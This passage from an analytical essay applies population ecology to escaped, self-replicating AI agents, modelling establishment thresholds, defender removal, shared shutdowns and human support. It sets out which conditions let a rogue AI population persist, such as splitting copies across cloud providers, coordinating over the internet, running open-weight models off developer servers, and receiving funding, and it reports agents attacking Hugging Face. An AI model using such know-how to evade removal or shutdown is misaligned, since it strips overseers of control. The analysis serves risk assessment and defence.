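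The available data don't give a precise value for β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to OpenAI's results for one, four and 16 agents. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model was set to do. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, it ranged from 0.113 to 0.328. With the example's other values, the threshold falls from about 1,800 agents to 88 as β rises across the first range, and from about 45 to 23 across the second. However, neither test involves agents setting up other agents, and each fit uses only three data points. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that the data are consistent with their model.

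The model also assumes that the agents divide the work well. Identical copies with identical instructions may all try the same things first, so the hundredth copy may add little. In OpenAI's data, 16 agents together wrote only about 4.5 times as much text as one agent on SEC-Bench Pro, and about 7.4 times as much on BrowseComp. Text volume is a crude measure of useful work, but this suggests that useful work grows more slowly than the number of agents.

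Crawley and Tanaka try several other assumptions about how useful work grows with the number of agents, N. If it grows as N^0.72, the threshold rises to about 1,700. If a shared channel or coordinator limits useful work, the threshold is about 550 in their example, but no population can grow when β is below about 0.026. In that case, halving β would rule out growth instead of raising the threshold to 13,400. If extra agents get in each other's way and can't be left idle, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow. A population that reached 2,600 would stop growing but could stay at that size, so it would still have established.

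Crawley and Tanaka assume that a successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. That is reasonable if the group finds a way into a large data centre that every agent can then use, but not if it steals an account with room for only 16 agents. If 463 agents made one joint attempt to steal such an account, they would gain about three agents on average and lose 93. Splitting into 29 groups of 16 would add about 46, still only half of what they lose. Collaboration therefore creates a threshold only if a successful attempt by a larger group can also add more agents.

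The example also assumes unlimited resources. Suppose instead that κ falls in proportion to the share of usable computers that the agents already occupy. With 10,000 usable computers, no population in the example would grow, whatever its size. With 20,000, populations between about 570 and 4,800 agents would grow. Scarcity can therefore prevent takeoff as well as limit the population's final size.

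*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) draws on models of whole ecosystems as well as single populations, and derives three indicators of AI risk from them. Ecosystem models usually let the numbers of competitors and predators change. For escaped agents, the competitors could be criminals who take the same computers, and the predators could be security teams that expand after an attack. Crawley and Tanaka hold these conditions fixed to isolate the effect of population size.

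### Are larger populations easier to find?

Larger populations are probably easier to discover, but not necessarily easier to remove. If defenders have a 0.1% chance per day of noticing any given agent, a single agent has a 97% chance of going unnoticed for a month. If there were 500 such agents, defenders would notice the first within about three days on average.

The outcome then depends on whether defenders can trace one agent to the others, for instance through a shared payment account. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the fraction lost is the same at every size, though they suggest letting it vary. In their example, a tenfold larger group succeeds only six or seven percentage points more often. If better detection also raised the fraction lost by seven percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, the population would shrink at every size.

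A large population could also overwhelm the defenders. A team that can remove 50 agents a day removes 10% of a population of 500 but only 1% of a population of 5,000, much as insects destroy a smaller share of a large acorn crop. In Ånestrand's (2025) fictional scenario, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, governments can't remove all the rogue agents without closing most data centres, so they concentrate on the most harmful ones. The share removed might therefore rise with population size at first, then fall once defenders reach their limit.

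### Bad luck and shared shutdowns

Crawley and Tanaka's equations track the average population, which can differ from what usually happens. In the example with κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, a joint success makes the group 80% larger and a failure makes it 20% smaller. At 463 agents, the average change is zero. But the geometric mean growth factor, which describes the typical course over many attempts, is about 0.94, a loss of 6% per interval. There is about a 15% chance that the first ten attempts all fail, which would leave around 50 agents.

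The geometric mean exceeds one only if joint attempts succeed at least about 27.5% of the time, which requires about 7,800 agents. The correction is smaller if each attempt changes the population less. With κ = 0.1 and μ = 0.02, about 620 agents would be enough. This calculation assumes the results of successive attempts are independent.

Chance also matters for agents that work alone. If copies are lost at 80% of the rate at which they are added (d/b = 0.8), the extinction formula for small populations gives a single copy's line an 80% chance of dying out. The chance that twenty independent lines all die out is only about 1%. Extra copies help a great deal in this case because the population can grow, and the main risk is that early losses wipe it out.

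But escaped copies may not be independent. Suppose there is also a 50% chance of one early shutdown that removes every copy.

| Copies at the start | Chance of persisting with independent losses | Chance with a possible shared shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 34% |
| 20 | 99% | 49% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

Beyond about 20 copies, adding more barely improves the population's chance of persisting. If the same risk returned every year, the chance of lasting three years would be at most 12.5%, even for a million copies.

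The likelihood of a shared shutdown depends partly on how the agents run. Agents that use stolen access keys rely on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut them all off. Agents that run a downloaded open-weight model on other people's machines can't all be cut off this way, but they may share a software flaw or a recognizable pattern of network traffic.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models unsafe behaviour that spreads between agents through the text they exchange, while their weights stay the same. Its calculation for independent agents is only a baseline, because common model versions and shared prompts can make failures cluster. The same similarities could plausibly make rogue agents easier to stop together. The model also includes agents that return to normal by themselves, so the number of rogue agents can fall without any being shut down.

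### One escape, several escapes or several models

The terms for animal releases can apply to AI agents by analogy. Propagule size would be the number of copies that get loose in one escape, and propagule number would be how many separate escapes occur. Colonization pressure would be the number of different models that get loose. These parallels are inferences that nobody has tested on escaped agents.

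Suppose 20 copies work alone, and each has a 20% chance of founding a lasting line. Defenders have a 50% chance of removing each group early, independently of the others.

| How the copies are divided | Chance that at least one group persists |
|---|---|
| One group of 20 | 49% |
| Two groups of 10 | 69% |
| Four groups of 5 | 81% |
| Twenty single copies | 88% |

A group here means all the copies that one action by defenders can remove. If cloud providers act separately, copies at four providers form four groups. If the developer finds a way to recognize its model anywhere, all the copies form one group. Ten escapes of the same model may therefore protect against extinction much less than ten releases of beetles on separate farms.

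Releasing different models would protect an escaped population against a countermeasure that works on only one of them, but not against stricter identity checks at every cloud provider. Two versions of one open-weight model may share most of their weaknesses, so counting models can overstate how varied the population is.

More models also make it more likely that at least one persists, even if none is especially capable. If 20 unrelated models each had a 5% chance of persisting, the chance that at least one would persist would be 64%. As with bird species on islands, a success might then be better evidence that people released many models than that the surviving model was especially capable.

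Splitting the agents into separate groups is a disadvantage if they need each other. In the example with a threshold of 463, a group of 600 would grow, while two isolated groups of 300 would shrink. Parrots on two islands can't help each other find food, but agents at two cloud providers could still work together over the internet. They might gain the safety of separate sites without losing the benefits of a large group, but both groups would then depend on the link between them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a message board inside OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company could in principle have closed that board.

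If AI agents escaped at different times, later escapes could restart a population that had died out, as later arrivals did in Koontz and colleagues' beetle experiment. But only 82% of the beetle populations that had temporarily died out were alive at the end of the experiment, compared with 92% of the other populations that received repeated releases.

For software, the first escape could make later ones harder or easier. Defenders may close the route that the first agents used, whereas the beetles' flour didn't become more hostile in response to them. But early agents could also leave behind stolen passwords or human accomplices. *Invading a mutualistic network* describes a biological parallel, in which early arrivals increase the numbers of the native partners they depend on, which helps later arrivals settle.

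### People who help and agents that change

Deliberate human support could keep a population going even if it can't sustain itself, as with the budgerigars on Tresco, which bred only while people fed them. In Ånestrand's scenario, people likewise support many of the agents by giving them money to get started. 70% of the agents concentrate on earning more, and most of these pay part of their earnings to the people or companies that deployed them, which gives the deployers a reason to replace any that defenders shut down. Another 20% carry out cyberattacks and start with resources from governments.

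Temporary support could also carry a population over a threshold. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, again with κ = 1, a group of 16 shrinks on average. If people added ten agents in every interval, the average population would pass the threshold of 463 after about 70 intervals and could then grow without further additions. Adding just over five agents per interval would eventually be enough. Cutting off the supply before the population reached the threshold would let it shrink again, so it matters whether defenders find the people supplying the agents as well as the agents themselves.

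*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* has about 100,000 rogue agents by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027. No population of that size is publicly known, so the scenario's early dates look wrong, though its account of human support could still apply later. Growth in the scenario also slows as resources run short, unlike in Crawley and Tanaka's main model. In the online discussion, one participant argued that the more capable model in the story would need too much computing power for its rogue population to exceed a few million.

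Agents might also adapt, as a declining animal population sometimes does through evolutionary rescue. Suppose 20 agents work alone, each making one attempt per interval, and their number falls by 10% per interval. They make about 200 attempts before dying out. If one attempt in 1,000 reveals a lasting improvement that all of them can copy, they have an 18% chance of finding it in time. With 200 agents, the chance is 86%. More copies help here even though the agents at first succeed too rarely for their population to grow.

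This advantage shrinks if identical copies keep repeating the same failed attempts, and defenders can improve their methods too. A better model may also replace the old one. In Ånestrand's scenario, a more capable model leaks and quickly displaces most of the existing rogue agents, but the total rogue population grows.

### Why no biological rate carries over

The 50% establishment rate for birds depends on which birds people chose, how many they released, where they released them and which failures they recorded. We can't use it, or the rates for other animals and plants, to estimate how often agents can obtain computers or how quickly defenders remove the agents.

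The number of founders doesn't apply to AI agents either. The range that mattered most in Cassey and colleagues' analysis, 10 to 100 founders, comes from organisms with particular birth and death rates, many of which need mates, as agents do not.

The formula for independent founders can be used for software if its assumptions hold, because it requires only that members add others and are lost at known rates. For agents, researchers would have to measure those rates while defenders were removing copies, and check how often one action removed many copies at once.
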